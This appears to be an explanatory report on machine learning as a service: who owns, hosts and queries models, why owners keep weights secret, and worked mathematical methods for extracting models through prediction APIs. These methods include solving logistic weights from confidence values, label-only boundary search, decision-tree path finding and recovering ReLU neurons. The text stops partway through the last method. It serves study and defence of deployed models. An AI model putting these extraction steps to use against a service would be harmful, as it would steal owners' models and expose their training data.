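# Machine Learning as a Service: What Hiding a Model Behind a Prediction API Does and Does Not Protect

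## The three parties and what it means to isolate a model

Machine learning as a service is the business of running models on remote computers and letting customers use them over the internet, usually for a fee per query. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it, as do companies that train large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question in English, and gets an answer, while the model stays on the server. These platforms provide application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of conventions that let one program call another. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides them into training APIs, which customers use to build their own models, and prediction APIs, which they use to send inputs to a finished model.

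A prediction API has to be open to strangers, while the model behind it is often a trade secret. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a tension between the two, because anyone allowed to query a model can collect samples of its behaviour and, with enough samples, may be able to rebuild it. How well the model stays secret depends on who runs the machines and how much information the answers contain.

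### What a model is, and what happens in a call

Mathematically, a trained model is a function f that takes an input x and gives an output f(x). One of the simplest, logistic regression, takes a list of d numbers (income, age, existing debts) and computes

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

a value between 0 and 1 that a bank might read as the probability that a borrower will repay. Here w is a list of d numbers, one for each entry of x; w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries; and β is one more number. A training algorithm works through past cases with known outcomes and picks w and β to fit them. These d + 1 numbers are the model's weights, and after training they stay fixed. Anyone who has them can compute every answer the bank's model will ever give.

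Deep neural networks chain many such steps. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a paper on stealing models and detecting the theft, describes a layer as multiplying its inputs by a matrix of weights, adding a list of numbers and applying a simple non-linear function before passing the result on. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and which non-linear function each one uses. Architecture and weights together determine what the model does, so even a very expensive model consists of a file of numbers and a description of how to combine them. California's law on frontier AI models, in the text that CounselStack publishes, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts.

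A call to a prediction API begins with a request from the client's program. OpenAI's example request for developers contains an account key, the name of a model, a setting for reasoning effort, and the text of the question. The server checks the key and turns the input into numbers, a step that Tramèr and colleagues call feature extraction. One of their examples is counting the individual words in an English text. Some services leave this step to the client. The server then evaluates f using the weights in its own memory. A language model repeats this evaluation for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it adds to the answer. Finally, the server discards some of the results and sends back the rest, often with a record of usage for billing, but without the weights.

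### Owner, provider and client

The model owner trained the model or paid for its training, and is harmed if someone copies it. The service provider runs the machines that hold the model and answer queries. The client sends the queries and may be honest or malicious. Published sources use these terms loosely. Juuti and colleagues and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, both call the model's owner the "model provider", even when someone else runs the machines.

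A single firm can fill all three roles, as when an email company trains a spam filter, hosts it and queries it with its customers' email. Outsiders then reach the model only through the product. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and its entry *AI Model Access* lists this indirect access alongside access through a public API. OpenAI is both owner and provider when it sells access to its own models over its own API, but its clients are outsiders.

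In other cases the owner rents a cloud, as with Amazon Bedrock, a service on which AWS hosts other companies' models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team operates a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each owner in each region. After the owner delivers its model, AWS copies the owner's software into that account. The owner cannot access the account, so it sees neither the logs nor the clients' prompts. Poolside, which offers models through Bedrock, tells its customers that the models sit encrypted in such an account and that Bedrock does not store or log what clients send. The owner has to trust AWS with its weights and rely on AWS for most of the monitoring for clients who are trying to copy the model.

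Who reads the queries depends on the contract, whose terms can change. Anthropic requires human review of traffic to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, as a condition of access. AWS's *Data retention* explains that on Bedrock, AWS does this review itself, keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and does not pass them to Anthropic. A client who has not opted in gets an error. An earlier version of *Data retention* described a setting, required for certain models, that let Bedrock share clients' data with model owners. AWS now labels that setting as legacy and shares no data under it.

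A customer may also train a model on a provider's platform and sell queries to others. Of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues compared in 2016, Google and BigML allowed this. Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, while BigML's price for the same number ranged from $0.10 to $5, depending on the subscription. Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not let customers download the models they had trained. So a customer could own a model, in the sense of having supplied the data and paid for the training, but be able to do no more with it than any other user. Providers had a reason to prevent downloads, since they might recover the cost of training from later query fees, which customers could avoid by extracting their own models.

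The client may also be a middleman. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for Microsoft's security reviewers, warn that an authenticated customer can build its own product on the API. The person typing the query may then be unknown to the provider.

### What each party protects, and from whom

Each party has something to lose to the others. The table lists each party's assets against the two kinds of attacker that matter most, a dishonest client and someone who controls the machines. The second kind includes the service provider, a rogue employee and an intruder.

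| Asset | Who loses | What a dishonest client may do | What someone in control of the machines may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Owner | Rebuild a working copy from the answers | Copy the file |
| Training data | Owner, and the people the records describe | Infer records or their features from the answers | Read data uploaded for training |
| Correct behaviour | Owner and honest clients | Find inputs that the model gets wrong | Alter the model, for instance by planting a hidden bypass |
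| Revenue | Owner and provider | Use a copy instead of paying per query | Run or sell the stolen model |
| Content of queries | Client | Little, since the API shows each client only its own traffic | Read, keep or pass on the queries |

The right-hand column includes providers as possible attackers because the guide by Marshall and colleagues lists a malicious provider that tampers with a customer's model and one that recovers a customer's training data. Correct behaviour matters most when the model is itself used for security. Tramèr and colleagues give spam and fraud detection as cases in which an adversary who learns the model can often evade it.

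Keeping the weights on a server stops a client from copying the model file, but the client can still do everything else in its column. It also makes the problem in the last row worse, because a client who ran the model locally would not have to send its queries to anyone.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers sort attackers by how much of the model they can see. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute anything from them, including gradients, which measure how the output changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A grey-box attacker sees some internals, such as the probabilities of individual tokens, but not the weights.

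Papers define "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" differently, so results about "black-box attackers" can rest on different assumptions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including the training data, so a thief who has the weights but not the data counts as grey-box. NIST also classes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights as grey-box, whereas Juuti and colleagues call that attacker black-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that companies might give to outside safety testers, and puts raw reasoning text under black-box access and token probabilities under grey-box.

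Whether a model is isolated from someone depends on whether that person has the weights. This matters in practice because, according to MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, an attacker with the whole model can prepare and check an attack offline, where the owner is unlikely to notice. A black-box attacker has to experiment on the live service, where every attempt costs money, counts against any rate limit and may appear in a log. The number of queries an attacker can afford, or can send without drawing attention, is the query budget. Someone without the weights can still have access to a model's internals, though. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company could let testers work with gradients and other internals through a special API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

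### What an API returns

The provider decides how much of the output to pass on. Suppose a model sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The least the provider can usefully return is a label, such as "7", which carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

Confidence values reveal much more than the label alone. They are the probabilities the model assigns to each class, here ten numbers that add up to one, so nine of them can vary, each to many decimal places. An image that gets 0.52 for "7" and 0.47 for "1" is close to the border between the two classes, which the label alone would not show. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values when Tramèr and colleagues examined them. Three years later, the Microsoft guide included a question for reviewers about whether a model returns raw confidence scores that somebody could record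 and duplicate.

Confidence values come from logits, the raw scores z₁, …, zₘ that the model computes for its m possible outputs. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₘ).

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to that constant. A language model's possible outputs are the tokens in its vocabulary, and an API may return logits or log probabilities for each token of the answer. Charnock and colleagues count these values as internals because an outsider can use them to work out details such as the width of the model's layers.

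A reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working out an answer, is harder to place on this scale. It contains no internal numbers, but it shows the steps to an answer, so it supplies worked solutions to anyone who wants to train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting of the company's API returns the raw trace. The client gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and on several recent models a request to reveal the reasoning in the ordinary answer may be refused. Anthropic says it summarises the trace to prevent misuse. OpenAI also hides the trace, though it bills for it and reports its exact length in tokens. Both companies can give the client an encrypted copy to send back with the next message, so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning without the client being able to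 read it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, to return the raw trace by default. Withholding it there would protect little, since anyone can download the model's weights, run it and read the trace.

Documentation also reveals information about a model and its training data. The services in the 2016 comparison told clients which input features a model expected and their types, and BigML added the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the training data.

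### Isolation, and what the attacker keeps

Isolation is any arrangement that lets clients query a model but not read its weights. Juuti and colleagues distinguish remote isolation, where the model runs on a server, from local isolation, where it runs on a phone, car or drone that the attacker may possess. Local isolation typically relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor meant to keep code and data secret even from whoever operates the machine.

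The paper assumes that both forms of isolation protect the model equally well and that physical access does not help an attacker get past them. The experiments do not test this assumption, which lets the paper study what the model's answers alone reveal. The assumption is harder to meet for the local form, because the owner of a phone can work on the chip undisturbed for months, while an attacker who wants the weights from a server has to get into somebody else's network or building. Only attacks on the protected hardware can show whether it withstands that kind of access.

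*PRADA* assumes an attacker who cannot access the model's weights but can send inputs of its choice, up to a query budget, and receive labels or full sets of confidence values. The attacker knows the input and output sizes and the architecture, including the shape of each inner layer and the type of non-linear function. It also knows what the classes mean (digits, say, or types of vehicle), so it can guess what a normal input looks like, and it has a few natural examples of each class. It does not know the exact distribution of the training data.

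It is hard to keep an attacker from knowing what the classes mean, since, as Juuti and colleagues remark, a classifier whose classes meant nothing to clients would be of no use to them. Tramèr and colleagues had nevertheless assumed an attacker with no idea of the model's purpose. Knowledge of the architecture is a stronger assumption, as Google's service in 2016 did not even disclose which training algorithm it used. This assumption may overstate how well Juuti and colleagues' attacks would work against a service that hides its architecture, but it also makes for a harder test of their detector.

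Four attacks remain possible through a working API:

- In model extraction, the attacker rebuilds the model from its answers, exactly or approximately, often by training a substitute model to imitate it.
- With an adversarial example, the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong.
- Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data.
- Model inversion means reconstructing features of the training data from the model's outputs, in many cases from its confidence values.

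None of them requires a break-in. Marshall and colleagues observe that many attacks on machine learning start from legitimate access to an API.

Whether someone can get at the weights directly is therefore a separate question from what the API's answers reveal while the weights stay hidden. NIST makes much the same distinction. Its own classification covers attacks on the models and leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to existing cybersecurity classifications. A measure that helps with one problem may do nothing for the other. Encrypting the weights on disk will not hinder a client who trains a substitute model on the API's answers, nor will returning only labels stop an employee from copying the weights file.

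Side channels leak information through how a service behaves rather than through its answers, and some of them work even when the boundary around the model is intact. Zhao and colleagues name timing and power consumption as examples. Any client can time a reply, so an intact boundary does not hide response times. Measuring the power a chip draws usually requires access to the machine, which is already close to a breach.

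## Why owners keep models secret and sell access instead

Many owners keep their model's weights on a server and sell access, even though they must pay for the machines that answer every query and they lose customers who want to run the model themselves. Publishing the weights would cost almost nothing. Owners give their reasons for selling access in price lists, contracts and stock-market filings, and most of these reasons concern money or control.

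### The first prediction services

The commercial prediction services of the mid-2010s sold machine learning to customers who had data but no systems for training and running models. The table shows the terms of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues compared in 2016.

| Service | Could customers download the models they trained? | Could they charge others for queries? | Price to others per 1,000 queries |
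|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | – |
| Microsoft | No | No | – |
| Google | No | Yes | $0.50 or more |
| BigML | Yes | Yes | From $0.10 to $5, depending on the subscription |
| PredictionIO | Yes | No | – |

BigML let customers download their own models and charge other users for each query, so keeping a model secret benefited the customer who owned it. Amazon and Microsoft allowed neither downloads nor resale, so secrecy there mainly benefited the provider.

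### Recovering the cost of training

Training a model is a large expense that comes before the first sale, while each answer afterwards costs little to produce. Suppose an owner spends $1 million on training, charges $1 per 1,000 queries and spends $0.20 per 1,000 to run the model. The owner makes $0.80 per 1,000 queries and recovers the training cost after 1.25 billion queries. If the weights were public, a competitor with no training cost could charge $0.30 per 1,000 and still make a profit. The owner could match that price, but would then need 10 billion queries to recover the training cost.

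Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling shares to the public, shows how large these sums have become. Anthropic mostly charges by use, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence", and expects such charges to remain the substantial majority of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Its total revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of October it was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports.

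An owner that spends heavily on computing has a strong reason to stop anyone else from selling its model for less. Computing is Anthropic's biggest expense. The company spent $7.3 billion on it in 2025, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These totals cover both training and answering customers' queries, so they do not show how much any one model cost to train. Anthropic is close to break-even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also committed at least $417 billion to computing since the end of 2025, and must make many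 of those payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

Selling access through other companies' clouds makes a model less secret than it looks to clients. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 through their cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, and they keep a fee on each sale. All three also build or sell competing models. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own products. When the cloud company runs the model as well as billing for it, as AWS does on Bedrock, the owner's secret weights are on a competitor's machines.

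### When copying pays

Someone who copies a model through its API pays for the queries and then for training a substitute on the answers. Copying makes financial sense when the two together cost less than buying the predictions or building a model from scratch. Let p be the price of a query, q the number of queries the copier needs, T the cost of training the substitute and B the cost of building a comparable model independently. A rival that would otherwise build its own model saves money if

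qp + T < B.

A client that would otherwise keep paying for predictions has to run the copy as well, at a cost of s per query. If it expects to make N queries in all, it saves money if

qp + T + Ns < Np.

If a good copy of the invented model above requires 20 million queries, at $1 per 1,000, and $30,000 of training, it costs $50,000 in total. That is a twentieth of the $1 million a rival would otherwise spend on training. An ordinary client saves only $0.80 per 1,000 queries by using a copy, so it would have to make 62.5 million queries to recover the $50,000. A shop that sends 5 million queries a year would need twelve and a half years, and the model would be long out of date by then. The financial temptation is much greater for competitors and very heavy users than for typical customers. The owner can't easily deter a rival by raising the fee, because doubling it would raise the cost of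 the copy to only $70,000 while also doubling every honest client's bill.

Simple models can be much cheaper to copy. The longest extraction attack that Tramèr and colleagues ran against a live service took 4,013 queries, which would cost between 40 cents and $20 at BigML's prices.

The rule assumes that the copy is as good as the original. With language models, the benefit is harder to estimate because a rival may use another company's answers only to improve a model it is already building. The core question for Interconnects, a research blog on language models, is how much performance Chinese developers gain from distilling American models. A smaller gain justifies spending less on queries.

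### Terms of service and trade secrets

Contracts expose anyone who copies a model to legal risk. In one set of customer terms, Anthropic forbids customers to train competing AI models with its services, resell the services without approval, or reverse engineer or duplicate them. The company publicly invoked its terms in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) against three Chinese developers it accuses of copying. It does not object to distillation itself, and notes there that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones.

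A contract binds only the people who accept it. Foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The users in those conversations had legitimate accounts, but a developer that buys the logs may never have accepted the model owner's terms.

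Trade-secret law can protect a model even without a contract. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Weights on a guarded server fit this description well, but an owner that publishes them for anyone to download gives up this protection permanently.

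The Act treats theft, bribery and espionage as improper ways to obtain a secret, but it exempts reverse engineering. An employee who walks out with the weights file is therefore in a much worse legal position than a client who trains a substitute on answers it paid for. This helps explain why owners ban reverse engineering in their terms. It is less clear whether distilling a competitor's model breaks the law. *License to Distill*, an analysis published by the investment firm Variant, interprets Anthropic's accusation as a claim that it does, and sets out to test that claim.

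Zhou's newsletter article *The China Clause* (2026) summarises the risks to its models that Anthropic disclosed to investors in its S-1. The company says that third parties have tried to copy, distil or reverse engineer its models, in part through systematic API queries, and may keep trying. It warns that competitors could use the results to launch cheaper products and to reproduce its models' abilities without its safety controls. It describes the weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies and thieves. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also fears someone could get a job there under a false identity, or an outsider could pressure an employee to share data.

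Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely a theft is. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The commission does not vouch for the contents of the S-1 either, according to the filing's cover. Anthropic's statement that people have already tried to copy its models deserves more weight than its list of possible events, because it describes past events and investors can sue over false claims in a prospectus.

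### Models that lose their value once known

Some owners would want to keep their models secret even if they gave every prediction away for free. A simple spam filter might give a message 3 points for the word "free" and 2 for "prize", subtract 1.5 for "meeting", and block anything above 4. A message with "free" and "prize" scores 5 and is blocked. A spammer who has the weights can see that adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3.5, and can check every message this way before sending it. Real filters are far more complicated, but Tramèr and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that detect malware and network intrusions. These models work partly because they are secret, whereas a translation tool works just as well when everyone knows its weights.

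A model can also expose the people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of digitised health records, which a hospital might use to train a model that suggests diagnoses. Many attacks that recover information about training data work better when the attacker has the weights. Some kinds of model reveal training data without an elaborate attack. Kernel logistic regression, for example, makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored examples, which can come straight from the training set, so publishing the model can reveal some of the records.

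### The power to refuse and withdraw

Control over users became an argument for selling access with OpenAI's early language models. In 2019 the company announced GPT-2 but held back the full model, citing fears that people would use it for spam or fake news. Some researchers objected, and The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. OpenAI then released the model in stages to give people time to study it. It later told the NTIA, a US government agency gathering views on open weights, that it had seen no significant misuse and had published the full weights.

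The company took a different course with GPT-3, a far more capable model, which it released only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research and its work on safety and policy. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford an API. The company could also respond to misuse by restricting or ending a customer's access, but it could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

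At first OpenAI tightly controlled access to its API. It admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before launch, asking who the end users were and how freely they could generate text. It promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also upgraded its models centrally, so every client got the improvements without installing anything. In 2023 OpenAI extended its secrecy beyond the weights. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety.

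Two of these arguments support offering an API but not keeping the model secret. A hosted service helps clients that lack the hardware or want automatic updates, but the owner could run that service and also publish the weights. Other companies could then host the same model for clients without hardware. The arguments from revenue and misuse, however, depend on nobody else having the weights.

Governments can also use this control. In June 2026, according to Zhou's summary of the S-1, the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions. A developer could not have suspended access to weights that people were already running on their own machines. The episode also gives clients a reason to want such weights, since a US government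 decision cut off a service they had paid for.

### The case for open weights

Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of this control, but many clients prefer open weights. In 2025, when OpenAI announced its first open language model since GPT-2, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that startups and developers had asked to adapt models to specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and have full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). A few months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). The same article reports a more commercial interpretation from Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks, who thought that value was moving from models to the systems that organisations build around them. On that view, an open model would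 give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want its API.

Privacy is a large part of the appeal, and a provider's rules on keeping and reading queries can lose the owner business. Thezvi lists data retention on Fable among the problems behind Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026.

Open models are also close behind closed ones and often cheaper. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail by only about four months. It also says the Chinese company Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, but nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform still went to Anthropic. Vercel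 may not be typical of the market, but its customers were sending much of their routine work to open models while still paying a premium for a closed one.

That premium does not last long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company earns most of a model's revenue in a period only slightly longer than the open models' lag. Secrecy has to hold for months to be worth a great deal, and after that competition reduces its value even if nobody steals the model.

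The same lag weakens the safety argument. If open models match closed ones about four months later, withholding weights mainly delays misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages on the idea that even a delay is useful because it gives people time to prepare. How much a delay helps depends on the danger. Four months is long enough for a bank to fix a known software flaw, but not for a society to adapt much to convincing machine-written propaganda.

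Critics suspect that talk of safety serves commercial ends. Tom's Hardware observes that American AI companies present distillation as a national security threat and want the government's help against it, although cheap copies would also hurt their business. It adds that these companies arguably trained their own models on material they had no right to use, such as pirated books. It also does not think that Chinese developers publish their weights out of altruism. The suspicion is reasonable, but an argument that benefits a company can still be correct, and published weights are in fact impossible to recall. OpenAI was also open about its commercial motive in 2020, when it listed revenue first among its reasons for selling access.

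### Why the documents cannot settle the motive

Price lists and filings are good evidence of what owners charge and what they tell customers and investors. They are much weaker evidence of why owners keep models secret, because an owner worried about revenue and an owner worried about misuse would both keep their best model closed. The two would treat older models differently. An owner that cared only about revenue would have little reason to hide a model that nobody paid for any more, while one that cared only about misuse could safely publish any model weaker than those already free to download.

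OpenAI's history contains evidence for both motives. It held back GPT-2 before it had any product to protect, then released the weights when the misuse it feared did not appear, which suggests its concern was sincere. In 2025 it returned to open models when customers were asking for them and, by Altman's account, the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead. This suggests the market mattered too. Neither decision involved a flagship model that was earning the company money, the case where the two motives are hardest to tell apart.

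## Mathematical results: recovering a model exactly from its answers

A prediction API cannot give useful answers without revealing something about the model's weights. *Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), from the notes for an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, points out that a client with unlimited queries can always rebuild a model that someone was able to train in the first place. In practice, the number of queries matters, and it is surprisingly small for several common kinds of model.

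A client can choose its inputs, which gives it an advantage over someone who trains a model from scratch. In Ozer and Yun's example, a line through the centre of a circle splits the points on the circle into two classes. Someone learning from random labelled points needs roughly 1/ε of them to place the line to within ε, because few random points fall near it. A client can query the midpoint of the range where the line must lie, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. For an error of one in a million, the client needs about 20 queries instead of roughly a million examples.

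### Finding the boundary from labels alone

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) used this kind of halving search against linear classifiers, which include many spam filters. A linear classifier computes w·x + β and gives a positive label if the result is above zero. Suppose a model has two inputs, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, and the attacker knows none of these numbers. The input (0, 0) gets a positive label. Starting from there, the attacker finds that the label flips when the first input alone is lowered to −0.25, or when the second alone is raised to 0.5. The first input moves half as far, so its weight is twice as large in magnitude, and the directions of the moves show that the first weight is positive and the second negative.

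Labels reveal the weights only up to a common factor, since w = (4, −2) and β = 1 would give the same label for every input. The relative weights are still enough to copy every decision. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find them to any chosen precision with a polynomial number of queries, meaning the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Their proof needs inputs that vary continuously. Many spam filters only record whether a word is present, so there is no range of values to halve. For such filters, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But a spammer does not need to recover the whole filter, and their second algorithm finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. They tested it on two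 filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with an attacker who could add or remove 1,000 common English words. The median attack took 25,000 test messages against one filter and 10,000 against the other. The attack failed to start in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second.

### Solving for the weights

Confidence values make the attacker's work much easier. Tramèr and colleagues started with logistic regression, which returns a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)). Turning the formula around gives

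ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker can calculate the left side from the answer. The right side is linear in the d + 1 unknown weights. Each query therefore supplies one linear equation, and d + 1 independent queries determine the whole model. For the model above, three queries are enough:

| Query | Confidence returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
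| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. This also fixes the scale of the weights, which the labels could not determine.

None of these queries depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set. On their two-class test models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the original's by less than a billionth.

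The same calculation works on part of a modern system if the last step is linear and the client can compute its inputs. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models under encryption, describes a final layer that takes 768 features. When the service returned a full set of scores, 769 queries recovered the layer exactly. With labels alone, the attack needed 12,000 to 200,000 queries.

With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to fit the unknowns numerically, much like training a model. Tramèr and colleagues copied a five-class regression with 530 unknowns in 530 queries. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. The method isn't guaranteed to recover the network exactly, because the fitting can settle on weights that are close but wrong.

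An attacker can also use a copy to carry out other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to approximate a face-recognition model, then used the copy offline to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the model's training data. They estimated that the same reconstruction would have taken about 800,000 queries to the original.

### Tracing the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a customer's income is above $40,000, and the results lead to an endpoint called a leaf. Each leaf has a fixed label and confidence value. Since the confidence does not vary smoothly with the input, an attacker cannot recover the tree by solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence value to identify which leaf an input had reached.

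Their path-finding attack starts with a random input and changes one feature at a time. In their example, an item of size 50 and colour red reaches a certain leaf. Changing the size to 0 or 100 returns a different label or confidence value, so the attack uses binary search to find the range of sizes that reach the original leaf, which is 40 to 60. Trying the other colours shows that only red items reach it. The attack repeats this process from each new leaf it finds until none remain unexplored. If two leaves share a label and confidence value, the attack can miss the question that separates them.

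BigML made decision trees easier to extract by accepting queries with missing features. Evaluation stopped at the first node that tested a missing feature and returned the value stored there, so an attacker could recover the tests from the top of the tree down. On a tree with 318 leaves, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, would be harder to copy than single trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents algorithms that reconstruct both, producing copies that provably match the original's predictions on every input.

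### The tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then ran their attacks over the internet against two commercial services. Every copy in the table matched its target on 100% of the inputs they tested.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Artificial points in circles | 278 | 28 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
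| Amazon | Logistic regression | Income of adults | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The most expensive of the Amazon attacks cost 15 cents. Amazon converted some inputs before passing them to the model, for instance by sorting numbers into bins, and did not fully document the conversion. The attackers found the bin edges by searching for the input values where the output jumped.

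Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on public data. The experiments therefore show that the real APIs returned enough information to copy these models, but they are not evidence that anyone had stolen a customer's model. The models were also simple, though of the types that these services sold at the time.

### What removing the confidence values achieved

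The obvious remedy is to return only labels. For two-class linear models, this raised the average number of queries needed for an exact copy from 41 to about 2,050. That is about 50 queries for each unknown number, which is unsurprising because each answer carries at most one bit. For models with more classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 26,000 queries on average instead of 260 to reach more than 99.9% agreement. At Google's minimum price, that would raise the bill from 13 cents to $13.

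Neural networks were harder to copy. About 108,000 queries per model produced copies that agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test data, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a larger attack would be cheaper than paying for predictions. Returning only labels made extraction up to 100 times more expensive, which may deter someone trying to save on fees but not someone trying to get past a fraud detector.

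Rounding the confidence values has less effect. Rounded to two decimal places, the three answers in the worked example become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and solving the equations gives w = (1.95, −0.98) and β = 0.49, which are close to the true values. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places did not hinder their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks using labels alone. Attacks on some decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, because they tell leaves apart by their confidence values and rounding makes more of those values identical.

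### Kinks in a neural network

Fitting weights numerically gives an approximate copy of a neural network, but an exact method exists for networks built from ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each of these neurons computes w·x + β and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output changes linearly with the input. A graph of the output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink is where a neuron switches.

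Suppose that a network has one layer of these neurons, called a hidden layer, between input and output. One neuron has the weights (2, −1) and β = 0.5, and the network multiplies its result by 3. The attack on it has three steps:

1. The attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs and uses pairs of nearby queries to measure the slope of the output. Wherever the slope differs between two points, there must be a kink between them, and the attacker narrows down its position, here (−0.25, 0).
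2. It measures how the output responds to each input on both sides of the kink. The neuron contributes nothing on one side. On the other it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the first slope and 3 × (−1) = −3 to the second. All other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so subtraction leaves (6, −3), which is the neuron's weights times 3. The factor is harmless, because the attacker can divide the neuron's outgoing weight by the same amount. The value of β follows from the fact that w·x + β is zero at the kink.
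3. It works out the sign. A neuron with the opposite weights, (−2, 1) and β = −0.5, would switch off exactly where this one switches on and produce the same change of slope. To tell them apart, the attacker looks for a change of input that affects only this neuron and checks which direction alters the output.

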